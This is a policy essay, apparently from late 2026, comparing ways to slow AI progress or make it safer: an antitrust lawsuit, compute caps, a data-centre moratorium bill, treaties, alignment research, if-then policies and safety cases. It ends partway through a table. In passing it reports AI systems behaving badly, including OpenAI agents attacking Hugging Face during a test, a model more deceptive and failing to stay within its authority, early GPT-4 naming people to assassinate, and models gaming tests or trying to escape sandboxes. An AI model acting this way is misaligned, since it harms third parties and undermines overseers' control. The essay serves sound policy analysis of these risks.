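On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They hope to represent other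 paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Two days after Amodei called for an antitrust waiver, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The court may want evidence of a more definite agreement, because executives can agree in public that progress should be slower without agreeing on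 how much slower or on what each company will do.

The case is still at an early stage. In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge has since refused to let the company separate itself. The suit was still only a proposed class action on 16 November, when Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported the ruling in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

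Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation the law already allows. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which American authorities said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. But that statement does not necessarily cover agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal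 regulators for a broad exemption.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object if each company decides for itself to slow down for safety. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces individual accountability. But a company that slows down alone lets careless rivals catch up. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies are legally allowed to slow down in the way most likely to backfire, but not to make the agreement that would prevent this.

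A government could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law don't have to make a deal with each other. It could also apply the limit only to the most advanced models, so that smaller firms could catch up. The competition objection is therefore strongest against private agreements among leading companies and rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

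## Which strategies address pace alone, and which safety alone?

Most strategies that address pace alone restrict chips or what people may do with them. This is because a government that wants one limit for every developer needs something it can count and inspect, and chips are the obvious choice. Strategies that address safety alone change or examine the models.

### Caps on training compute

AI keeps improving even when governments cap the computing power used in a single training run, because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. The factor of three is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which works out to 2.8-fold a year.

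If governments freeze the largest training run at its present size, effective compute grows only as fast as algorithms improve. What would have been five years of progress then takes *T* years, where 3^*T* = 15^5, so

*T* = 5 · ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 12.3 years.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same freeze stretches five years of progress to 5 · ln 30 / ln 6 ≈ 9.5 years. AI also advances faster at this rate, with or without a cap, so those five years contain more progress. A capability level five years away at the slower rate would be only four years away at the faster one, and a freeze would push it to about seven and a half years away.

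A freeze multiplies the waiting time, so it adds more time when the dangerous level is still far off. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a freeze adds more than seven years when superintelligence is five years away, but only about 18 months when it is one year away. Governments would gain the most time by acting early, when they have the least evidence that they need to.

The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute. They may not, since researchers need computing power to test new methods. If the freeze halved the rate, so that algorithms became three times as effective every two years, five years of progress would take almost 25 years. But a cap on individual training runs would still let companies buy more chips for experiments, and AI systems already do part of the research. Companies could also let a model of the permitted size work longer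 on each question, since the cap doesn't cover computing power used after training. The true delay could be well above or below 12 years.

How a cap affects the final risk depends on how much it slows safety work. In the earlier example, safety work had to advance at least 0.8 times as fast as AI but advanced only 0.5 times as fast. Slowing AI by a factor of 2.5 raises that ratio to about 1.2, so safety work could lose a third of its speed and still finish in time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the ratio rises only to 0.95, and safety work can lose no more than about 15% of its speed. A cap on training runs should slow safety researchers less than most other limits would, because they can use the chips that companies are barred from combining into larger runs. Those spare chips also create an overhang, so governments need a plan for raising the cap.

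### The data-centre bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to restrict data centres instead of training runs. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, nobody in the United States could start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre. The ban would cover sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

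Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the measure a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, using chips taken from customers. If a company's largest training run uses a tenth of its chips, the run could grow tenfold before the ban limited it, which would take 17 months at fivefold growth a year. After that, American companies would be in roughly the same position as under a training-run freeze. Safety researchers would have to compete with paying customers for a fixed supply of chips, so the bill could slow their work more than a cap would.

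The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that federal officials review AI products before release to ensure they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity". Others are that people do not lose their jobs to AI, that the public shares in the companies' wealth, and that new data centres create union jobs, have local consent and do not raise electricity bills. Any of these could keep the moratorium in force after researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely. Congress could also end it early, since a later law can override this one even if its conditions have not been met.

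Of the conditions, product review bears most directly on the final risk, but it would come too late for some of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company could use AI systems for its own research without ever releasing them. The bill also requires quarterly reports on each site's water use, noise, wages and other matters, but not on which models a company trains there.

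The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium. Democratic senator John Fetterman refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". The idea gained new support around the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Senator Josh Hawley, whose plans included a moratorium, urged his fellow Republicans to legislate before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

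On 17 November, House Democrats renewed their own call for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about energy prices, a strained electricity grid, and polluted air and water. People who share those concerns could help stop construction, but they would have little reason to keep opposing it once data centres had their own clean, cheap power.

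### Export controls

The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today, so at first the ban would cover the whole world. This partly answers Fetterman's objection, because Chinese companies would lose access to American chips too, although they could still build data centres with chips made in China. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls the approach unilateral disarmament and predicts that other countries will overtake America's leading companies. How true this is depends on how well foreign developers can manage without American hardware.

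Ordinary export controls slow a rival but not developers at home. As long as the developers at home are ahead, the frontier advances as fast as before and their lead grows. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, cutting a rival's computing power from a third of the leader's to a tenth would add about 14 months to the time the rival needs to match a model the leader has already trained.

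Those months lower the final risk only if the leader spends them on safety. If it keeps racing, the controls may determine who builds superintelligence first without making it any safer. The controls can also make an agreement with the targeted country harder to reach. The version in the bill at least offers other governments access to the chips if they pass similar laws.

### Threats and treaties

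In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe how states could deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project through covert cyber attacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' situation.

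This kind of deterrence doesn't require anyone to agree about alignment. A government that thinks loss of control is a hoax may still decide not to race for superintelligence because it expects its rivals to stop it. But those rivals would have as much reason to attack a safe project as an unsafe one, because a superintelligence that faithfully obeys another country's government also threatens them. Evidence of alignment would therefore not protect the project's data centre. The threat of attack also does little to slow gradual progress that falls short of a bid for dominance.

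To act in time, states would have to know how close a rival's project was, but even the companies' own testers struggle to judge their models, and a wrong guess could start a war. Carlsmith mentions a more cooperative version, in which countries that have agreed on limits build their data centres so that the others can attack them if the agreement breaks down.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to halt AI progress, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, tracks AI chips to check compliance, and prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The research ban would address the main gap in a compute cap, which is that algorithms can keep improving. If the scale of training stayed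 frozen and the ban held algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, progress that would otherwise take five years would take about 74 years.

During a halt, only the research that the treaty still allowed could reduce the final risk. Carlsmith warns that the most extreme halts leave no clear room for the alignment research that is supposed to justify them. Scher and his colleagues want the halt to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so somebody has to do the research that would show when it can. Alignment researchers often have to train models and sometimes learn how to make them more capable. Inspectors would therefore have to permit one part of a project and forbid another.

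Free Beacon doubts that such a treaty would hold, citing the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified it, and four more countries have built the bomb since. Free Beacon argues that America's promises to defend its allies did far more than the treaty to limit the spread. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts nuclear non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination. Four new nuclear powers in more than 50 years is a good record for a treaty meant to buy time, but it would be a poor one for a permanent ban on superintelligence, since a single violator might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

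Grace also argues that societies hold back valuable technologies more often than people think. Her examples include human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement to avoid it, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Most of her examples would not have given any country a decisive military advantage, so they are better evidence that restraint is normal than that it would survive rivalry between great powers.

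### Strategies that work on the models

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) distinguishes work that makes AI systems better aligned from work that helps people avoid building or releasing misaligned ones. Alignment training is the first kind of work. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

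If alignment training worked at every level of capability, it would lower the final risk without delaying anything. But developers need time to check it on each new model, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be more deceptive than its predecessor. AI systems can speed up some of the research, though so far mainly on faults that people already know how to measure.

Interpretability is most useful when a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. A model that deceives its testers may still show signs of the deception in its internal calculations. Finding those signs lowers the risk only if the developer then retrains the model or decides not to use it, and a developer in a close race may do neither.

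Testing also depends on somebody being willing to stop. Researchers can improve their tests with "model organisms", which are models they deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Anthropic did something similar when it trained a model on 80 of its faulty environments. A bad result can slow AI down if it is convincing and the company acts on it. But a good result from an unreliable test can speed it up, and Guest and colleagues warn that a false sense of security may lead people to drop precautions they would otherwise take.

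Published safety research can reach developers whom nobody can slow down. A careless company that would never have paid for alignment research might still use a free method if it is cheap and quick to apply. As Carlsmith notes, a company that has left the race can also publish such research. But if every method adds months to training, rivals in a hurry will ignore them all, and only a limit on pace would give those companies a reason to wait.

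Publication can also help developers build more dangerous systems. For findings with both uses, Guest and colleagues suggest sometimes sharing them only with people who work on safeguards, though they acknowledge this would make it harder for other scientists to check and build on the results. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes publishing less research in general. She describes a journal that would verify a result and record who found it first but withhold the details, much as the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A laboratory that stopped publishing altogether might slow its rivals, but it would also deprive them of its safety methods.

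### When safety research speeds up AI

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that made AI more useful. Guest and colleagues cite some experiments in which it improved models' summaries and others in which it made models more likely to refuse harmful requests. This training also made GPT-4 more useful, so customers had more reason to pay for it and OpenAI had more money for the next model. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained the same way, reportedly led Google's parent company to declare a "code red" and focus on AI products.

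The history of GPT-4 also shows that the method can increase risk when developers apply only part of it. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, then to avoid harm. An outside tester of the early version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, naming them and giving a reason for each. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but a company or government could deliberately stop training at the same point. It could also hide its own crimes by training a model to refuse questions about them, using the methods that make other models refuse to help with weapons.

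Interpretability has also sped up AI. In 2023, researchers who had found a way for models to handle longer texts wrote that they could not have done it without inspiration from interpretability. Progress in interpretability can also help companies comply with laws that require them to explain automated decisions, which lets them sell AI in more places. Warnings about AI can speed it up too. Guest and colleagues observe that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all exist partly because their founders were concerned about the dangers of AI. They think incidental discoveries may matter little overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

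Safety research that speeds up AI can still be worth doing. If safety work advances half as fast as AI, a discovery that speeds up safety work by 30% and AI by 10% raises the ratio of safety progress to AI progress from 0.5 to 0.59. A discovery that speeds up safety work by 10% and AI by 30% lowers it to 0.42. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to fund the work that reduces risk most relative to how much more useful it makes AI, such as detecting unusual behaviour or making models less inclined to seek power. Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for the rest.

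Partial success in alignment can also do harm, by moving a system into what Guest and colleagues call a "dangerous valley". Suppose releasing a model would gain society $1 billion, all of which goes to the company. A catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, of which the company would bear $10 billion. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the company's expected loss is $2 billion, so it does not release the model. If alignment research cuts the risk to 5%, the company's expected loss falls to $0.5 billion and it releases the model, although society's expected loss is $5 billion. Society gains from the release only if the risk falls below 1%. Until then, somebody has to be able to stop the company, and alignment research cannot give them the power to do so.

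*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, claims that alignment research no longer has a widely shared definition under which it is robustly good for the world. Each kind of alignment research can backfire, but that doesn't show that it usually does. Guest and colleagues describe problems with alignment work but expect it to be very beneficial overall if people guard against them.

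### Stephen Casper's case against alignment research

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he supports a pause and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He doesn't oppose all safety research. About half of his own work is technical, including safeguards that survive the retraining of a freely available model on harmful data.

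Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* mainly argues that the people who would cause an AI catastrophe are very unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their time. Nuclear technology already does what its users want, since reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. If AI spreads as earlier technologies did, some of the people who control it will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and alignment would make their AI do what they want more reliably.

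Casper adds that better alignment makes advanced AI arrive sooner and concentrates power. He says that blaming the danger on the machines is convenient for AI companies, because the solution they offer could earn them trillions of dollars. He also thinks people are probably already good enough at alignment. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* also raises the concern about concentrating power, though its author describes it as "mostly vibes".

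One commenter on Casper's essay compared alignment research to safety precautions in virus laboratories. The commenter considers the Wuhan Institute of Virology's precautions for studying potential pandemic viruses inadequate, but thinks it was still worth inventing the strictest ones, known as biosafety level 4. In the commenter's view, some people should make strict precautions cheap and convenient, others should press laboratories to use them, and others should argue against doing the research at all. Casper agreed that level 4 should exist, but said his complaint was that frontier companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. This position is easier to defend than a call to halt alignment research completely, because it leaves room for work that companies would otherwise neglect.

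His nuclear comparison also leaves out what alignment researchers fear most, which is that a superintelligence, unlike a reactor, might have aims of its own. Careful developers can't follow good practice if nobody has discovered any that works. Another commenter argued that people who could control or align powerful AI could use it to solve many of the institutional problems that worry Casper. Casper replied that this view can easily justify harmful actions, and that he does not expect AI to let a small regime take over the world.

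The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make GPT-6.1 Astra stay within its authority but failed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment is already good enough. But Anthropic traced faults in its models to poorly checked training environments. Better oversight might have prevented those faults without any new discovery about alignment.

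The disagreement depends heavily on how likely people think loss of control is. Casper puts his overall probability of doom at 5% to 10% and worries more about a few companies growing extremely powerful and enfeebling the public. Someone who shared Greenblatt's estimate of a 40% risk of AI takeover would find it much harder to give up alignment research. Casper's two positions are consistent while a pause holds, because nobody is building the systems that need aligning. If the pause failed, developers would build those systems with old methods, without the years of research that could have been done. Carlsmith also favours restraint, but he thinks serious work on alignment is worthwhile even if the problem is hard.

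### The strategies compared

| Strategy | Lever | Effect on pace | Effect on final risk | What it needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute cap** | Size of the largest training run | Stretches five years of progress to roughly 9.5 to 12 | None directly | Safety research that keeps most of its speed |
| **Data-centre bill** | Construction and upgrades of American AI data centres | Slows American companies once they have used their spare capacity | None directly; product review may help | Chips for safety research and checks on unreleased models |
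| **Export controls** | A rival's access to chips | Slow the rival, not the leader | Lower it only if the leader spends its longer lead on safety | A leader willing to slow down and work on alignment |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Fear of attack on a bid for dominance | May stop a final dash, but not gradual progress | None directly; a mistake could start a war | Reliable evidence of how advanced a project is |
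| **Halt treaty** | Training runs and research | Could delay superintelligence for decades if enforced | Falls only through the research it permits | Room for alignment research and a test for ending the halt |
| **Alignment training** | The model's behaviour | Can speed AI up by making it more useful | Lowers it if the methods still work on stronger models | Time to check each new model |
| **Interpretability** | Knowledge of the model's internal workings | Small; can help developers design better models | Lowers it if developers act on what they find | Somebody able to stop a faulty model |
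| **Testing** | Knowledge of the model's abilities and behaviour | Slows AI if companies heed bad results; false comfort can speed it up | Lowers it if the tests are reliable and people act on them | Authority to delay training or release |
| **Published safety research** | Methods that every developer can use | Can speed AI up if the findings have both uses | Lowers it even for developers who do no safety research | Enough time for rivals to apply the methods |

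## How do strategies that tie pace to safety work?

Some strategies combine the two aims by making further AI development conditional on safety. People agree in advance on a trigger, such as a model reaching a dangerous ability, and pause development when it occurs. They then do safety work and collect evidence that it has succeeded. If somebody decides the evidence is good enough, development restarts until the next trigger.

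OpenAI went through such a cycle in August 2026. It paused its largest training run after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). During the pause, staff trained models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and to gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI chose the trigger, did the work and judged the result itself. Biologists had completed a similar cycle fifty years earlier, with many more people involved in the decision.

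### The halt on recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues objected that the bacteria might spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

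The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or had ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed on ways to prevent the spread. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. Most research could then go ahead, although they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

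The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. For some experiments, the guidelines required that no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria survive outside the laboratory. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as the research continued with little sign of harm.

| Step | Recombinant DNA | How it can fail with AI |
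|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Scientists saw a specific danger before doing the experiments | Testers miss the dangerous ability, or the company moves the threshold |
| **Stop** | A small research community deferred two kinds of experiment | A rival carries on, or existing models keep speeding up research |
| **Safety work** | Biologists weakened bacteria and designed secure laboratories | Researchers lack time, staff or a method that works |
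| **Evidence** | They counted surviving bacteria | The model recognises the tests and behaves well in them |
| **Decision** | Scientists agreed on principles, and a public funder made them rules | The company that wants to continue judges its own case |
| **Restart** | Work resumed under containment, and the rules loosened with experience | Capabilities jump, or the first serious failure comes too late to correct |

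The biologists needed containment that would hold if their experiments turned out to be dangerous, but they did not have to prove that the experiments were harmless. AI companies use the same approach when they train models in sandboxes. Because bacteria don't look for a way out, a count of survivors in one test is a good guide to the next. Tests are a less reliable guide for an AI model, which can search for flaws in its sandbox. Containment also suited the biologists because they could learn most of what they wanted to know inside a closed laboratory. Companies build AI to work for customers, so they eventually have to give it access to the outside world.

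The biologists also gave up less by stopping, because they deferred only two kinds of experiment and continued the rest of their research. A developer cannot easily separate out the dangerous part of a training run, because the training that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking. Developers have far more money at stake as well. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November 2026.

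### If-then policies and how companies weakened them

AI companies have tried to set their triggers in advance through if-then policies. If a model reaches a certain dangerous ability and the required safeguards aren't ready, the company halts further development until they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting in all three company policies it compared.

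METR's policy director, Painter, explains the design in a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. A model reaches one common threshold when it can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company would then need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests. It would also need to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because thieves could train the refusals away. For a model that automates AI research, the company might need security strong enough to resist a foreign state, or arguments about alignment that nobody can make yet.

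These policies let people with very different expectations agree on a plan. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept a rule that doesn't slow development until tests show the danger is closer. Painter has also seen companies put more staff and money into safety once they have such a policy, because unfinished safety work could delay their next product.

The trigger depends on tests that can show what a model can't do. METR built research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected testers to find it increasingly hard to devise tasks that models fail. Companies would then have to argue that a model is safe despite its abilities, because they can control it or because it is aligned, and that claim is much harder to test than a lack of skill.

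A company can also rewrite its own policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had defined everything it promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in 2024 and its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise had also included early-warning tests, which were missing.

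The change in February 2026 was more serious. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, already allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

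The companies have a reasonable argument for such clauses, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. METR's original proposal allowed a company in this situation to continue if it thought stopping would be worse, but required it to tell the authorities that the risk was now intolerably high and to call for government intervention. The public would then at least be warned when a company broke its limit. Without such a duty, the least careful serious competitor can set the standard for everyone, because its release gives each of the others a reason to lower its requirements.

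### Spending a lead

Anthropic's condition about competitors means it would pause only if it had a lead it could give up. Carlsmith warns that if every company races to build a lead that it can later use for safety, none of them may get much of one.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei considers this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, but no more than a quarter of the lead over Chinese models.

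Anthropic may not have had a lead over OpenAI, since the two companies' best models were level on Epoch's index that month. If so, Anthropic accepted some risk of falling behind, which is more than its February policy required. It plans to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, but only Anthropic can determine whether that condition is met.

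An outsider can more easily check a condition for ending a pause if it depends on what rivals do. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggested that Anthropic release no new model at its top two levels until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or another company caught up. Anyone could have seen whether Anthropic kept to this. But a competitor's progress could have ended the pause whether or not Anthropic's models had become safer.

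### Safety cases

Under an if-then policy, a company may continue unless tests reveal a danger. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the company has to show that it is safe to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Builders and operators of other dangerous technologies have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model. Under its definition, a system is safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

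The reversal matters most when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI released Astra in early September even though its outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. A rule that stops a company only when it finds a danger allows release after an inconclusive test, but a company that needed a safety case could not release the model on the same result.

Later that month, OpenAI adopted part of this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge with each generation of models and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before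 release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the model cannot cause serious harm while it trains. To support this, staff would show that the model runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, on a cluster with no internet connection. They would also show that OpenAI's strongest existing models had tried to escape and failed, and that monitors would raise an alarm if the new model got further. The argument relies on containment because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment enough during training. It would be good evidence that the run was safe, but poor evidence about the safety of a finished model with access to customers' computers. The failed escapes would also show only that the sandbox holds against models like those tested, and the purpose of the run is usually to produce a stronger one.

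Carlsmith favors stricter requirements than any company has adopted. He thinks AI developers should produce safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear standards.

### Stopping at a high level of capability

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes applying the cycle to whole countries. The United States and China would let AI reach a high level of capability, hold it there while researchers used the systems for alignment work, and then resume advancing it. Most of the extra time would come late, when Larsen and his colleagues thought it would be most useful.

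Stopping at the right time is difficult because AI advances fastest when governments need to halt it. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, AI would advance 3.5 points if governments took three months to notice the trigger and agree to act. If AI-driven research had made progress ten times as fast, AI would advance 35 points in those three months, nearly twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The plan's ban on rapid, AI-driven leaps is therefore essential, because without it AI could easily pass the level at which governments meant to stop it.

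A late stop is also harder to maintain. Both countries would have systems close to superintelligence, so a government that broke the agreement, or a thief who copied the weights, would need little further progress to reach it. To restart, the two countries would have to agree that alignment had advanced enough, but the one that was behind could demand more evidence to gain time, while the leader could accept less. The plan would work better if they agreed on what evidence would be sufficient before they knew which of them it would favor.

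Governments can make some of these preparations before anyone decides to stop. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that the United States should take measures now that would let it slow automated AI research later, choosing those that do little harm if the risks prove overblown. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". If these measures aren't in place when a trigger occurs, the stop may come too late.

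### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would apply the cycle to every frontier company in the United States. He still rejects a pause, which he thinks is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes companies can build AI safely, but he wants them to slow down enough to do so.

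His first principle would require companies to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, not only before they release it. The second would have government agencies or licensed organisations test models, with the power to block their training or release. The third would require companies to let in the outside evaluators he had proposed in September. Parekh (2026) compares these evaluators to bank supervisors in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would forbid companies to train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

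The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Its staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait, which gives safety researchers a head start. If a new frontier model appeared every 90 days, safety researchers would have each model for 90 days before the next one arrived, and capabilities researchers would have it for 76. With a 60-day wait, capabilities researchers would have it for 30.

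Häggström scorns the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations would take Anthropic's models beyond human control, so the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same reasoning, Amodei's 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Amodei should adopt the longer wait unilaterally, or preferably stop altogether.

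His total is reasonable given his assumptions, but a waiting period slows a fast race more than a slow one. It would make little difference to a company that releases a new generation every six months. If AI systems could produce a generation every day, as Hammond fears, a 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to 15 days. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, however good AI became at research. The wait limits the pace this way only if each generation depends on the newest model. Companies could continue their research with the previous model during the wait, and as models improve, even that one will be very good at research.

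After the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic may use the model for capabilities research whatever its staff have found, so the wait alone does not make progress depend on safety. Only the thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle make progress conditional on better safeguards. He wants the thresholds in law because a single company that ignored voluntary commitments could still put the public at risk.

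OpenAI published a rival proposal on the same day. The company wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman also wants a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, because even an aligned system could escape control if nobody understood it. He would raise the limit as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable, he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

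The two companies disagree about who should set the thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Amodei relies on law and OpenAI on agreement between laboratories. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but notes that it covers only pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though its models learned to reason through long problems in that time. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed that change almost completely.

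### When should a pause end?

Different exit conditions lead to very different waiting times, even when people agree about the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the final risk starts at 20% and halves every four years.

| Exit condition | Wait in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed period**, such as 14 days or six months | As set | Nothing has to be safer when it ends |
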